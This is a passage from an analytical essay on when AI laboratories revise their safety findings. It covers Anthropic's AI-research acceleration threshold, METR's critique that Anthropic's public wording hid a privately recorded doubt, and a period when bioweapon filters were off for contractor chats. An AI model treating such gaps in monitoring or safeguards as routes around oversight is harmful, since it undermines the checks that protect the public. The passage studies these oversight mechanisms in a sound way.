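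The reviewers considered the test results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, and only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. They praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and a clear argument.

DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The review doesn't report a reply from the company on how long the case should last. The original safety case comes closest to an answer: it acknowledges several possible weaknesses but maintains that the argument will hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on Gemini's release or had written it purely as research. The lack of an end date matters less if the case was only research.

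### When laboratories update their findings

Anthropic combines a schedule with a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that the company committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The second report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July, so its findings were a month old when it was published.

Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for the threshold on AI that speeds up AI research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI rather than, say, more computing power.

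Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changes quickly. Version 3.1, released on 2 April 2026, defined this threshold more clearly after readers had pointed out unclear wording, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Anthropic described the April changes as minor, but when a company can redefine its own threshold, a statement that it hasn't reached the threshold needs to include the policy version.

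According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. The review before staff use matters because a company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. But a model can become more capable without moving to a new stage, for instance when researchers give it better tools.

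Google DeepMind's rule depends on regular testing and the alert thresholds. When the company introduced its framework in May 2024, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A trigger based on computing power has an advantage over a fixed schedule because tests become more frequent when development speeds up. But it would miss progress from better methods unless the company includes those methods in its estimate of "effective" computing power. Barrett and colleagues worked from version 3.0 of the framework, published in September 2025.

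### Was Anthropic's August report wrong when written?

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But it considered it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold "at the time". METR was therefore criticizing the report's description of July, not just noting that things had changed by November.

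According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

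The public wording was therefore misleading when Anthropic wrote it, because it omitted a doubt that the company had recorded privately. METR did not show that the statement was false, since a factor of 1.97 is below 2 and the real figure could have been lower. METR also studied Anthropic's data until 29 October, and later models made a lasting acceleration look more plausible, so some of METR's confidence about July may come from hindsight. Not all of it can, because the private report already contained the doubt.

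The evidence also changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and different assumptions about task difficulty moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't narrow the range themselves. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but the size of the speed-up was hard to determine.

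With that much uncertainty, the benchmark alone can't show on which day the factor passed 2. The baselines also differ, because METR compared recent progress with a period that included a relatively slow stretch, while Anthropic's policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was, for example, 20% higher than METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be a factor of only 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7 under the policy.

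Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In early November, the company wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, 88 days after the August report, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the policy included the words "or expect", Anthropic could act without settling whether the factor was 1.9 or 2.1.

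METR had noticed a related gap months earlier. In its review of the February report, it objected that the argument did not account for substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, which shows that outside criticism can prompt an update before the next scheduled report.

### Change that never crosses a line

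Suppose the acceleration had settled at a factor of 1.9. Anthropic would never have observed it reach the threshold of 2, but with risk reports every six months, as much progress would have occurred between assessments as in 11.4 months at the old rate.

Published estimates did rise towards the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists figures of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from the documents accompanying two of Anthropic's models, followed by METR's 1.9. METR's estimate also included unreleased models, so the figures don't all measure the same quantity, and the true rate may have risen less than they suggest.

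Rules based on defined changes have the same weakness when they apply to each change separately. Suppose the vendor of the hiring software updates it every month, and each update lowers the selection ratio for women by 0.01. No single update looks substantial, but after a year the ratio has fallen from 0.90 to 0.78. New York's annual audit would reveal the fall, but perhaps many months late, and the vendor would not have to do anything about it. The stroke program's plan prevents this kind of slide by holding every version to the same 90% minimum. A plan that only required each version to be within one percentage point of the previous one would allow a loss of ten points over ten updates.

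*R-BED* limits accumulated changes. Laboratories need a similar fixed reference, such as a limit on how far a new model may differ from the last one they fully tested.

Some failures involve no change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Because the gap existed from the start, a rule triggered by modifications would have missed it, and a capability threshold would have measured the models instead of the filters. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though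 not above "low". The February report was published while the filters were still off for those conversations, and its finding needed a check that they were running.
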